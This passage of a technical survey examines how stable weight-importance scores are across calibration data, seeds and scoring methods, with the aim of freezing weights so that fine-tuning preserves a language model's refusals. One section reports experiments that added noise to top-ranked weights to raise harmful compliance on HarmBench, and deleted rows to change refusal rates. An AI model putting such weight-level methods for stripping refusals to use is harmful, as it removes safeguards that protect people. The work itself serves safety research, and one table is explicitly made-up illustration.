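Suppose every weight has a true score, the average it would get over unlimited examples from the same source. Each single example gives the true score plus some noise. Let V be the variance of the true scores between weights, and s the variance of the noise on one example. Averaging over n examples leaves V unchanged and reduces the noise variance to s/n. Two separate draws of examples share the true scores but not the noise, so their scores have a correlation of

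V / (V + s/n)

If s = 16V, the scores from two draws of examples correlate at 0.50 with 16 examples per draw, 0.89 with 128 and 0.97 with 512. The masks agree less than these correlations suggest. If the scores are normally distributed, two draws share about 13% of their top 1% of weights with 16 examples, 52% with 128 and 74% with 512.

A developer can also use the formula to estimate s/V by scoring a model on two separate sets of n examples. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, the estimate is n(1 − r)/r. For example, if scores from two sets of 128 examples have a correlation of 0.80, the estimate of s is 32V, and a correlation of 0.97 would take about 1,000 examples per set.

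These numbers are only an illustration, because real scores are heavy-tailed. A few weights with very high scores can produce a high correlation even when the weights near the cut-off change rank. A few examples with very large gradients can shift many averages at once, even in a large set.

For gradient-times-weight, s = 16V may also be too pessimistic. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero and their gradients all varied equally, s would be about 1.6V, and the scores from two draws of 16 examples would correlate at 0.91. But that agreement would come entirely from the sizes of the weights, which have nothing to do with refusal.

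The n in the formula counts independent examples, but tokens within one example are not independent. *CoCurve* (2026), a curvature-based pruning method, tests the stability of its estimates on random halves of the calibration set. It splits the set by whole sequences because positions within a sequence depend strongly on one another. For the same reason, 128 refusals of 20 tokens each provide far less information than 2,560 independent observations.

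Using more examples reduces sampling noise but does not correct a bias in the choice of data. If every prompt is about fraud, the scores converge on the true values for fraud as examples are added. Two large samples could then produce almost identical masks that do a poor job of protecting refusals about drugs.

### Redrawing the calibration set

No one seems to have tested gradient-times-weight directly by comparing masks from repeated draws of examples for one unchanged model. In Li and colleagues' results, two regions, each containing the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, shared at least 67% of their weights on average, even though the prompts sometimes came from different sources. This suggests that redrawing 128 examples from one source should replace at most about a third of such a mask. Under the bell-curve assumption, that limit corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.95 and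 an s of at most about 7V.

Wanda has been tested on repeated draws of calibration data, but the results are perplexities instead of mask overlaps. Mi, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, drew three calibration sets with different seeds and used each to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B. They compared Wanda with their own score and with RIA, which replaces a weight's size with its relative contribution to its row and column.

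| Score | Perplexity, seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 7.89 | 8.19 | 7.76 |
| RIA | 7.27 | 7.28 | 7.26 |
| ACE | 7.11 | 7.11 | 7.12 |

Each set contained 128 passages of only 16 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens in all, compared with about 262,000 for the usual passages of 2,048 tokens. Wanda's perplexity was 7.26 with passages of 2,048 tokens and almost the same, 7.28, with passages of 128 tokens. Longer passages would probably reduce the variation between seeds too. Passages this short may also introduce a bias, because each token has at most 15 others before it as context.

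The five draws in *OPTIMA* fit this explanation. Perplexity was about 19 to 23, with a standard deviation across draws of at most 0.11. As a fraction of perplexity, that is about a fifth of Wanda's variation in the ACE experiment, although the models differ.

The score matters as well as the sample, because RIA hardly varied with the same three seeds, although its masks may still have differed.

Some quantities can be estimated consistently from a small calibration sample. *GRINQH* (2026), a method for running models at lower numerical precision, sets thresholds from calibration text. In each of five random draws, thresholds from 128 samples were on average within 1% of those from 1,024. Masks may be less stable, because a threshold summarises many measurements in one number, while a mask depends on the order of millions of separate scores.

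Researchers sometimes assume that results are stable across calibration samples without testing it. Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) use 128 calibration samples in *PALS* to decide how many weights to prune from each layer. They acknowledge that they "did not run a formal calibration sensitivity experiment". They expect each layer's statistic to be stable because it comes from about 262,000 tokens, and because earlier work found the pruning method Wanda stable across calibration subsets.

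Their main result covers nine seeds, with a mean perplexity of 10.96 and a standard deviation of 0.59. But the seed only affects which weight is removed when two have the same score, and every run uses the same calibration set. The small p-value they report for their improvement over Wanda therefore doesn't show how the method would perform with another calibration set. The spread is surprisingly large if the seed only breaks ties, so either many weights tie at the cut-off or the seed affected something else.

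### Noise in a gradient-based search for circuits

The closest direct evidence on gradient-based scores comes from research on circuits. EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients method that Hanna and colleagues tested, scores each connection with a gradient averaged over several steps. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits it finds depend on the sample of examples. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, they built 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples from the original with replacement, and reran EAP-IG on each one.

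Two circuits for the same model and task had an average IoU of 0.56, so circuits of equal size would share 72% of their connections. Circuits chosen at random would have an IoU near zero, because the circuits Méloux and colleagues list for the instruction-tuned Llama model have between 3 and 33 connections, while even GPT-2 small has 32,491 to choose from. The Llama circuits were less stable than those in GPT-2 small, which suggests that circuits in larger models may be less stable too. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an IoU of 0.8 under bootstrapping as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

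They trace the instability to the scores of single connections. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With EAP, a simpler gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So a connection's actual effect varies between inputs, and the approximation adds further noise.

Freezing masks could be more stable than these circuits. EAP-IG averages signed scores, which can cancel, unlike the per-example score that Wei and colleagues use. The IoU is also sensitive to single changes when circuits are small. Replacing one connection out of seven lowers it to 0.75. But masks could also be less stable, because a connection's score is steadied by summing the contributions of many activations, and a single weight's score is not.

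Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the noise by changing the score. EAP-IG weights every step along its path equally, while their version, CEAP, weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves there. They drew four sets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits from different sets overlapped about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more.

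With a better score, the circuit still depended on wording. Wu and colleagues also found a circuit for each sentence in the verb-agreement task. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Adding sentences from one template would make that template's circuit more stable but would never reveal the other one. If refusal works in a similar way, scores computed from a thousand harmful requests phrased as commands could miss weights that matter when the same requests are phrased as questions.

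Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed circuits less than bootstrapping did, with an average IoU of 0.80. This seems to conflict with the result on templates, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Different circuits may also have much the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP-IG circuits large enough to recover half the original accuracy were only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points more accurate on the group of inputs used to find them than on other groups.

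### Retraining the model

If training starts from new random weights, comparing two masks position by position means little. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so neuron 700 may do in one training run what neuron 12 did in another. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reports on five small networks for detecting computer intrusions, each trained from its own random start and then pruned. Their masks shared only about 12% of the surviving weights. That overlap could be chance, since two random masks that each kept 12% of the weights would overlap by the same amount.

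Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same trained model, so each weight already has a role before the runs diverge. The masks in *One Loop, Two Gains* also came from networks with identical starting weights, and they overlapped about ten times as much as expected by chance.

Even with a shared starting point, the ranking can change a lot. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned the early language model BERT on nine language tasks, with five seeds for each. They scored each attention head and feed-forward block as a whole, using the per-example gradient-times-weight score. They then removed the lowest-scoring parts in stages for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance.

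Agreement among the five seeds on which heads survived, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across tasks. A kappa of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each run had kept half the heads, two runs would have shared 58% to 66% of the heads they kept, compared with 50% by chance. Every run computed the scores on the same evaluation data, so differences in the examples cannot explain the disagreement.

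Near-ties between scores can probably explain why rankings change with the random seed. Prasanna and colleagues found that most attention heads had low scores at any stage of pruning, and that the method could have removed any of them with about equal success. The parts that pruning kept under all five seeds were more important. For most tasks they contained only 10% to 26% of the model's weights, but removing everything else lowered performance by only about 10 points on average. The order of parts in the middle of a ranking can therefore change while a small group of important parts stays near the top.

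More recent evidence concerns which weights training changes, regardless of their importance scores. This matters because freezing a weight has no effect if training would not have changed it anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a higher reward or that people prefer. This training typically changed only 5% to 30% of the weights by more than 0.00001. The researchers then compared which weights changed between pairs of runs.

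| What differed between the runs | Weights changed in each run | Share of the smaller set also in the other | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% | 23.0% |

All three overlaps are well above chance. They exceed it by 0.38, 0.48 and 0.47 of the largest possible amount. So changing only the seed disturbed the set at least as much as changing the data, or all three things together. However, each row comes from a single pair of runs, and the last row used a different starting model.

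The chance level in the table is also too easy to beat, because it assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that this format hides updates smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. That threshold is about 0.002 for a weight of 0.5 and about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. Small weights are therefore more likely to show a change in every run from the same model, whatever the task. A stricter baseline would compare random sets of weights with the same mix of sizes.

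*The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises the fixed threshold of 0.00001 because it can overcount or undercount unchanged weights, depending on their size. With a threshold adapted to the weights' number format, the paper found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged.

Two runs can also change the same weights in unrelated directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning and found them nearly orthogonal in almost every layer.

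A developer who computes a mask before fine-tuning can use the same mask for every training seed. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, tested such a mask, though they used it to choose which weights to train rather than which to protect. They computed Fisher scores for a small Qwen model from 800 maths prompts, then trained only the top 1% of weights with four different seeds. Average accuracy on a maths test rose from 22.7% to 55.0%, compared with 56.4% when they trained every weight and 31.1% with random masks of the same size. The mask therefore remained useful across training seeds. Zhang and colleagues did not redraw the 800 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mask depends on the calibration seed.

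## Changing the scoring method, and replacing the ranking with random choice

The experiments described so far kept the score fixed and changed the examples or the model. A developer also has to choose a score, and two scores that each give a stable ranking can still select different weights. The overlap between two selections doesn't show which is better, so researchers also test the effect of each, often with randomly chosen weights as a baseline.

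### Overlap between scores

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by absolute value alone. Wanda multiplies this value by an input norm, and gradient-times-weight multiplies it by a gradient. The three rankings should therefore be similar if the weights vary much more than the input norms and gradients do.

Wanda and magnitude pruning gave similar results when *All-in-One* (2026) compared pruning masks in layer 14 of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their masks agreed on 92% of the deleted weights in Qwen3-4B and 94% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the rank correlations between their scores were 0.94 and 0.96. SparseGPT was almost as close to magnitude pruning.

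These masks contain the lowest-ranked weights. Agreement at the top is probably much lower, because the largest weights are close together in relative terms. If weights follow a bell curve, the weight at the top 1% cut-off is only 22% smaller than the one at the top 0.1% cut-off, so a modest difference in input norms can reverse their order. If the input norms also typically vary by about 25%, independently of the weights, the rank correlation would be about 0.96, and the two scores would share about 92% of the lower half of the ranking but only about 46% of the top 1%. Real weights often have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, which would raise the 46% figure.

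Agreement between scoring methods also differs between attention and feed-forward matrices. Eswar and colleagues used magnitude, Wanda and average activation to score whole rows, and compared masks that covered 30% of the rows. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average pairwise IoU was about 0.72 in attention matrices and 0.44 in feed-forward matrices. In Qwen3-8B, it was 0.49 and 0.37. Random masks of this size would have an IoU of 0.18.

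Research on image classifiers had already found that similar formulas give similar rankings, but different kinds of formula often do not. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) ranked filters, which are small groups of weights that detect a visual pattern. Four scores based on the size of a filter's weights had rank correlations above 0.9 in most layers. Correlations between different kinds of score were often below 0.7. In some layers, the correlation was also this low between two versions of the Taylor score, which is related to gradient-times-weight. *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (2023), which studies networks that replace some of their connections during training, also reports that magnitude and two related scores selected similar weights to remove.

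Even two measures of size can rank filters differently when a single ranking covers the whole network. Huang and colleagues compared the sum of a filter's absolute weights with the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Within a layer, the two gave almost the same order. Across layers, the first grows in proportion to the number of weights in a filter and the second only with the square root of that number, so the first ranks filters with many weights higher than the second does. In one of their two networks, this made the overall rankings quite different.

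No published study seems to have directly measured the overlap between gradient-times-weight and Wanda masks for refusal. In the closest result, Eswar and colleagues found that integrated gradients and relevance propagation selected largely different rows for refusal. The top 1% of rows from the two scores had an IoU of 0.03 to 0.06, compared with about 0.005 for random masks, although deleting either set increased refusals.

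### Adding noise to the top-ranked weights

Qi and colleagues compared several scores by their effect on refusals. They ranked each model's weights using harmful prompts from AdvBench, added random noise to the top-ranked ones, and measured how often the model complied with 400 harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after they added noise to 1% of the weights.

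| Model | No noise | Random weights | Plain gradient | Wanda | Gradient-times-weight | Expected Safety Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3 | 15.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2 | 16.9 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 20.1 | 21.2 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.0 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
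| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the weights selected by each of the four scores mattered more for refusal than randomly selected weights. Expected Safety Impact, the score that Qi and colleagues propose, had by far the largest effect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding noise to 0.1% of the weights, selected by this score, raised the attack success rate to 42.4%. Adding noise to 1% of the weights, selected by gradient-times-weight, raised it less.

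Gradient-times-weight and Wanda had similar effects. The gap of 0.8 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct amounts to about three of the 400 requests.

On the Qwen2.5-14B base model, gradient-times-weight beat random choice by only 0.9 points, or about four requests. Qi and colleagues include this model as an example of one without strong safety training, and a score based on recorded refusals may measure safety poorly in a model that seldom refuses in those words. Expected Safety Impact relies on a judge model instead, and the choice of judge made little difference. Replacing Llama-Guard with GPTFuzz changed the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 59.1% to 59.3%. The largest gap at the 1% level among the seven models tested was 2.7 points, for Mixtral.

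The attack success rate may understate how well the other scores find weights that matter for refusal. The judge counted a response as a success only if it fully carried out the harmful request, so a model too damaged to write a coherent answer would count as a failed attack even if it no longer refused. Wanda and gradient-times-weight tend to give high ranks to weights that matter for text in general, so noise in those weights could remove both refusals and the ability to comply. Measuring the model's ordinary skills after adding the noise would distinguish this damage from a failure to find the right weights.

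The random baseline also does not show how much of the effect comes from the choice of layers. Qi and colleagues drew the random weights from the whole model, while their score favours the value matrices, part of the attention mechanism, in the middle layers. The value matrices together hold only about 1.7% of the weights in Llama-3-8B. A random 1% mask contains about 1% of the weights in these matrices, while a mask that concentrates on them could contain a large share. Adding noise to random weights from the same matrices might also have done considerable damage.

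*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) found that masking a tiny set of weights, chosen by a score that combines gradient and weight size, made a model's output collapse. When the same number of weights was chosen by gradient alone or size alone, the model still produced fluent, correct solutions. This suggests that the combined score finds weights that neither measure finds by itself. But most of the selected weights were in the last layers, so their location could explain some of the effect.

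Like deletion, the noise test shows that some selections contain weights the model needs for refusal, but not that freezing them would be enough to preserve refusal. The separate freezing experiment by Qi and colleagues includes a random control but not gradient-times-weight, so it doesn't show which of these scores is better for protection.

### When the layer budget does the work

Ranking all the weights in a network together determines both how many are selected from each layer, often called the layer budget, and which ones. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 weights each, and scores in the first layer are generally much higher. The top 200 might then include 190 weights from the first layer and 10 from the second. Selecting 190 weights at random from the first layer and 10 at random from the second keeps the budget but discards the ranking within each layer. If the network performs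 equally well with the random selection, the budget was enough to explain the result.

In 2020, Frankle and colleagues tested four methods that prune image classifiers before training, including gradient-times-weight. They shuffled each method's pruning mask within each layer, then trained the network. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for every method.

Before training, each weight is drawn at random from a distribution whose spread depends on the layer. Which weights in a layer are large is therefore a matter of chance, so a magnitude ranking contains no useful information except the differences between layers. Magnitude pruning still often competed well with the more elaborate scores. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning removed the same fraction of weights from each layer and no longer did as well.

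In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached the same conclusion and also tested whether the scoring data mattered. They computed pruning masks from images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images. These networks performed as well as those with masks computed from real data.

They then replaced scoring with a simple formula that keeps a smaller fraction of the weights in deeper layers, and chose which weights to keep within each layer at random. The table compares the test accuracy of these random masks with that of gradient-times-weight masks for the ResNet32 network.

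| Image collection | Weights removed | Gradient-times-weight | Random, with the layer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95% | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | 48.0 | 60.1 |

The large gap in the last row probably comes from a poor choice of how many weights to keep in each layer. Su and colleagues note that gradient-times-weight can leave some layers with only a few weights when it removes almost all of them. One reason is that raw scores may not be comparable between layers. Molchanov and colleagues found in 2016 that rescaling scores within each layer made several of them match the true effect of removal much better across layers.

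These results may not carry over to a trained model. Before training, the weights in a layer are interchangeable, so shuffling them gives another random starting point, and the weights that remain can still learn the roles the task requires. Training gives each weight a value that works together with the values of others. A mask for refusal applies to weights that already have roles, and fine-tuning is usually too short to reassign them.

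Frankle and colleagues found evidence of this difference. Shuffling reduced accuracy when they pruned by magnitude after training. When they trained a network for a while before pruning it by gradient-times-weight, the pruned network became more accurate and also more sensitive to shuffling. The ranking of individual weights therefore started to matter as the weights acquired their roles.

Su and colleagues also found that a method based on trained weights depends on data. With 90% of the weights removed from ResNet32, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.1% when the first round of training used all the images and 93.0% when it used half. This is weaker evidence about the mask, because the network kept its weights from the first round, and training on half the images would have made those worse too.

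In a trained language model, whether ranking works better than random choice can depend on the score. Eswar and colleagues repeated their deletion of the lowest-ranked 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B with randomly chosen rows, taking the same number from each layer as each score had. With the layer budget from integrated gradients, perplexity rose from 98 to 1,301, so the ranking within layers mattered a great deal. With the budget from relevance propagation, perplexity fell from 830 to 459, so at the low end of its ranking, relevance propagation was worse than random choice within the same layers.

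Procedures like that of Wei and colleagues select the same percentage of weights in every row, so every layer starts with the same share. At that point, the layer budget contains no information about refusal. Subtracting the weights that matter for ordinary tasks can make the shares unequal, because some matrices lose more weights than others.

### Fine-tuning with random masks

A random mask can reduce forgetting because it limits how many weights fine-tuning can change. In *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on coding, medicine, law, maths and creative writing, one after another. They measured how much the loss on each of the first four tasks rose from the end of training on that task to the end of the sequence, and used the average rise as their measure of forgetting. Gradient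 masks and random masks both reduced forgetting compared with training the whole LoRA adapter. Researchers who compared an importance-based mask only with unrestricted fine-tuning could therefore credit the ranking with a benefit that a random mask would also have given.

Sun and colleagues also show that comparing against an unmatched random mask can be misleading. LoRA multiplies two small matrices, B and A, and B usually starts at zero. Changing A therefore has no effect at first, so every weight in A has a gradient of zero. As a result, a gradient ranking selects weights only from B, while an ordinary random mask selects from both matrices. In this comparison, average forgetting was 0.437 for the gradient mask and 0.428 for the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

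When both masks selected 10% of the weights in B, forgetting averaged 0.449 with the gradient mask and 0.294 with the random mask, and it was lower with the random mask for all seven seeds. About 80% of the difference came from the medical task. A second model, Phi-2, gave a similar result with four seeds.

However, these masks selected the weights to train, not the weights to freeze. Sun and colleagues trained the weights that had the largest gradients on 64 general instructions. The model learned each new task better than with the random mask but forgot more afterwards. This fits the idea that changes to high-gradient weights have larger effects, both useful and harmful, which if anything gives some reason to try freezing them.

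The evidence from accuracy is less clear. On the two multiple-choice tasks, the gradient mask preserved accuracy better by an average of 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 4.8). The loss results favoured the other mask, but the confidence interval for accuracy includes an advantage for either one.

Qi and colleagues found that choosing weights by score had a much larger advantage over random choice when the aim was to teach refusal. They trained 1% of the weights of Qwen2.5-7B base on refusals of harmful requests. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 72.4% to 7.2% when they trained the highest-ranked weights, to 61.2% when they trained random weights, and to 6.0% when they trained every weight. This doesn't show that training on an unrelated task would damage refusal mainly by changing the highest-ranked weights.

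Sun and colleagues also changed the calibration data for their gradient mask from general instructions to examples from the tasks themselves. This replaced 42% of the selected weights (an IoU of about 0.41), so the mask looks rather unstable by the overlap measure. But the effect on forgetting was less than a tenth of the variation between seeds.

### A random control for freezing

To show that a ranking protects refusal, a study needs to compare the top-ranked weights with an equal number chosen at random from the same layers, and preferably from the same matrices. The made-up results below are for a model fine-tuned with four masks.

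| Frozen during fine-tuning | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| A random 10% of all weights | 27% |
| Random weights, with as many from each matrix as in the ranked mask | 17% |
| The top-ranked 10% | 15% |

The ranked mask reduces harmful compliance by 15 points compared with unrestricted fine-tuning, but only 2 of those points come from ranking individual weights. Freezing any 10% of the weights accounts for 3 points, and freezing more weights in the right matrices accounts for another 10.

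Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability would take roughly 35 to 40 runs with each mask. This estimate assumes a standard deviation of about 3 points, based on the median difference of 5 points between seeds in the runs by Cao and colleagues. A study would also need several random masks, since a single one could be unusually good or bad.

Eswar and colleagues used this kind of control for deletion. For five categories of harmful request, they deleted the rows of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that relevance propagation identified as promoting compliance. They compared the results with those from three random masks that deleted the same number of rows from each layer.

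| Category | Rows deleted | Refusal rate, selected rows | Refusal rate, average of random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

In this experiment, the choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered, so the result from pruning before training does not apply to every use of importance scores. However, the masks for medical and legal requests severely damaged the model's general abilities, and the experiment covers only one model and one score. Deleting rows that promote compliance is also a different intervention from freezing weights that support refusal.

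A random mask used as a control for gradient-times-weight should ideally contain weights of similar size to those in the ranked mask, as well as drawing them from the same matrices. The score favours large weights, where rounding in the 16-bit storage format is most likely to hide small updates. Without size matching, the ranked mask could therefore freeze many weights that fine-tuning would hardly have changed anyway, while the random mask blocks more actual updates.

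Masks that freeze 90% of the weights, as in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, overlap heavily by chance, so it is simpler to match the 10% that remain trainable. In each matrix, the control should train the same number of weights as the ranked mask leaves trainable, but choose them at random. The study should also check that both models learn the new task equally well, because a mask that leaves only ineffective weights trainable could preserve refusals by preventing the model from learning much.

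## Importance scores in continual learning and their drift during training

Researchers in continual learning have used importance scores to protect old skills since 2016, usually by making important weights harder to change instead of freezing them. Their experiments test whether changing the score changes how much a network forgets, and this effect matters more for protection than how much two masks overlap. More recently, researchers have studied whether a score computed before fine-tuning is still accurate halfway through it.

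### A penalty instead of a freeze

Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). EWC lets every weight train but adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

total loss = new-task loss + ½ × λ × sum over all weights of F × (w − old w)²

Here "old w" is the weight's value at the end of the old task, F is its Fisher score (the average squared gradient) on the old data, and λ is a constant the developer chooses. The penalty acts like a spring with stiffness λ × F that pulls each weight back toward its old value.

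A weight stops moving when the spring's pull, λ × F × (w − old w), balances the gradient from the new task. The three weights in the earlier example had Fisher scores of 0.01 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.05 for C. If the new task has a constant gradient of 0.1 for each weight and λ is 100, A settles 0.1 from its old value, B about 0.001 and C 0.02. A mask that froze only B would keep B at its old value and put no limit on A or C.

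Freezing is the extreme case, with an infinite penalty for changing any weight above the cut-off and no penalty for changing the rest. Near-ties at the cut-off should matter much less under EWC, because a 10% drop in a weight's score only reduces its penalty by 10%. However, EWC depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, and it doesn't hold any weight completely fixed.

The original justification for the formula treats the Fisher score as an estimate of how sharply the old loss curves upwards around the old weights. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) derives the same penalty without using curvature. In this derivation, the penalty approximates the average squared change in the loss on individual old examples, leaving out the terms that involve pairs of weights. It therefore discourages changes in the loss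 in either direction, including those that would improve the old behaviour.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in a paper with the same title as the original. On images of handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels scrambled, EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

Results for language models are less clear. In *FGGM*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 on eight tasks in sequence, including coding and summarising meetings. They compared EWC with masks that restrict training to the rows with the highest Fisher scores for the new task.

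| Method | General ability | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5 | 31.2 |
| All weights trained, no penalty | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Fisher mask, top 50% trained | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| Fisher mask, top 30% trained | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| Activation-size mask, top 30% trained | 55.2 | 44.1 |

EWC preserved general ability no better than unrestricted training. Its Fisher scores came from earlier tasks in the sequence, because none of the methods had access to the data behind the general tests. A penalty computed from one set of skills may therefore do little to protect others, so a developer who wants to preserve refusals would need to include refusals in the scoring data.

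The comparison doesn't show that masks are better than penalties in general. The two masks that left 30% of the weights trainable gave similar results although they used very different scores. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training fewer weights, which could be tested with a random mask of the same size.

### Three scores with a common core

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli proposed the first of two alternatives to the Fisher score that followed soon after EWC, in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). Synaptic Intelligence multiplies each weight's gradient by the change in the weight at every training step, and adds up the products to estimate how much that weight contributed to the fall in loss. It then divides the total by the square of the weight's overall change. The method collects its data during the original training, so a developer who downloads a finished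 model can't compute the score for that model's refusals.

Aljundi and colleagues proposed Memory Aware Synapses in 2018. The method scores each weight by how much a small change to it would alter the size of the network's output, so it needs no labelled data.

In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) showed that both scores approximate the square root of the Fisher score. For Synaptic Intelligence, this is an unintended side effect of how the score is computed. Each gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so it equals the true gradient g plus noise e. The score multiplies this gradient by the training step, which uses the same noisy gradient, so the result is roughly (g + e)². This contains the term e², which is always positive and so never cancels out. In Benzing's experiments, this unintended part was five to six times as large as the part the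 score was meant to measure.

The square root comes from the optimiser, Adam, which divides each step by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients. The accumulated products of gradient and step are therefore roughly proportional to v/√v, which is √v. Since v is itself a rough estimate of the Fisher score, Synaptic Intelligence tracks the square root of that score.

Memory Aware Synapses derives a related score from how much the network's output changes when a parameter changes. A confident network gives almost all the probability to one answer, so the change in its output depends mainly on g, the gradient of that answer's log-probability. The score is then approximately proportional to mean(abs(g)), which is about 0.8 times the square root of mean(g²) if the gradients are normally distributed around zero.

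The measured correlations support both derivations. The correlation between Synaptic Intelligence and √v was almost 1 on scrambled digits and about 0.9 on the first of six tasks built from the CIFAR collections of small photographs. This correlation fell on the later photograph tasks, where a strong penalty affected training, and returned to nearly 1 when Benzing weakened the penalty. The correlation between Memory Aware Synapses and the square root of the Fisher score was about 0.9 on digits and nearly 1 on photographs.

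Benzing also split Synaptic Intelligence into its intended and unintended parts and used each as an importance score. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Score | Scrambled digits | CIFAR photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Only the unintended part | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| Without the unintended part | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3 | 73.7 |
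| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Synaptic Intelligence worked as well or slightly better when its importance score kept only the unintended part, and worse when that part was removed. Good protection is therefore weak evidence that a score measures what its inventors intended.

Taking the square root of the Fisher scores doesn't change their order, so masks based on either version would be identical, but it does change the relative penalties on weights. If one weight's Fisher score is 100 times another's, EWC penalises an equal change to it 100 times as strongly, but only 10 times as strongly with the square root. Accuracy hardly differed, which suggests that EWC does not need precise ratios between scores, at least on these tasks.

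*Correlation of the importances of neural network weights* (Kutalev, 2022) compared scores layer by layer in a small network trained on scrambled digits. The Fisher score, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses correlated above 0.75 with one another in every layer. A fourth score, which adds up the signal passing through each weight, correlated with them at about 0.6 in the first layer and negatively in the last. Kutalev reports that this score still prevents forgetting about as well as the others, but does not explain why. Scrambled digits may be too easy a task to reveal a poor score.

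### Five ways to compute the Fisher score

The Fisher score has several versions, and papers rarely specify which one they use. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them in otherwise identical EWC runs. For each old example, the exact version squares the gradient for every possible answer and weights each square by the probability the network gives that answer. The other versions use fewer examples, only one answer per example, or combine the gradients of several examples before squaring.

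He tested them on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten kinds of object into five tasks of two kinds each. The table gives each version's average accuracy over 30 runs at its best penalty strength.

| Version | What it squares | Accuracy (standard error) | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Gradients for every possible answer | 84.91 (0.65) | 972 |
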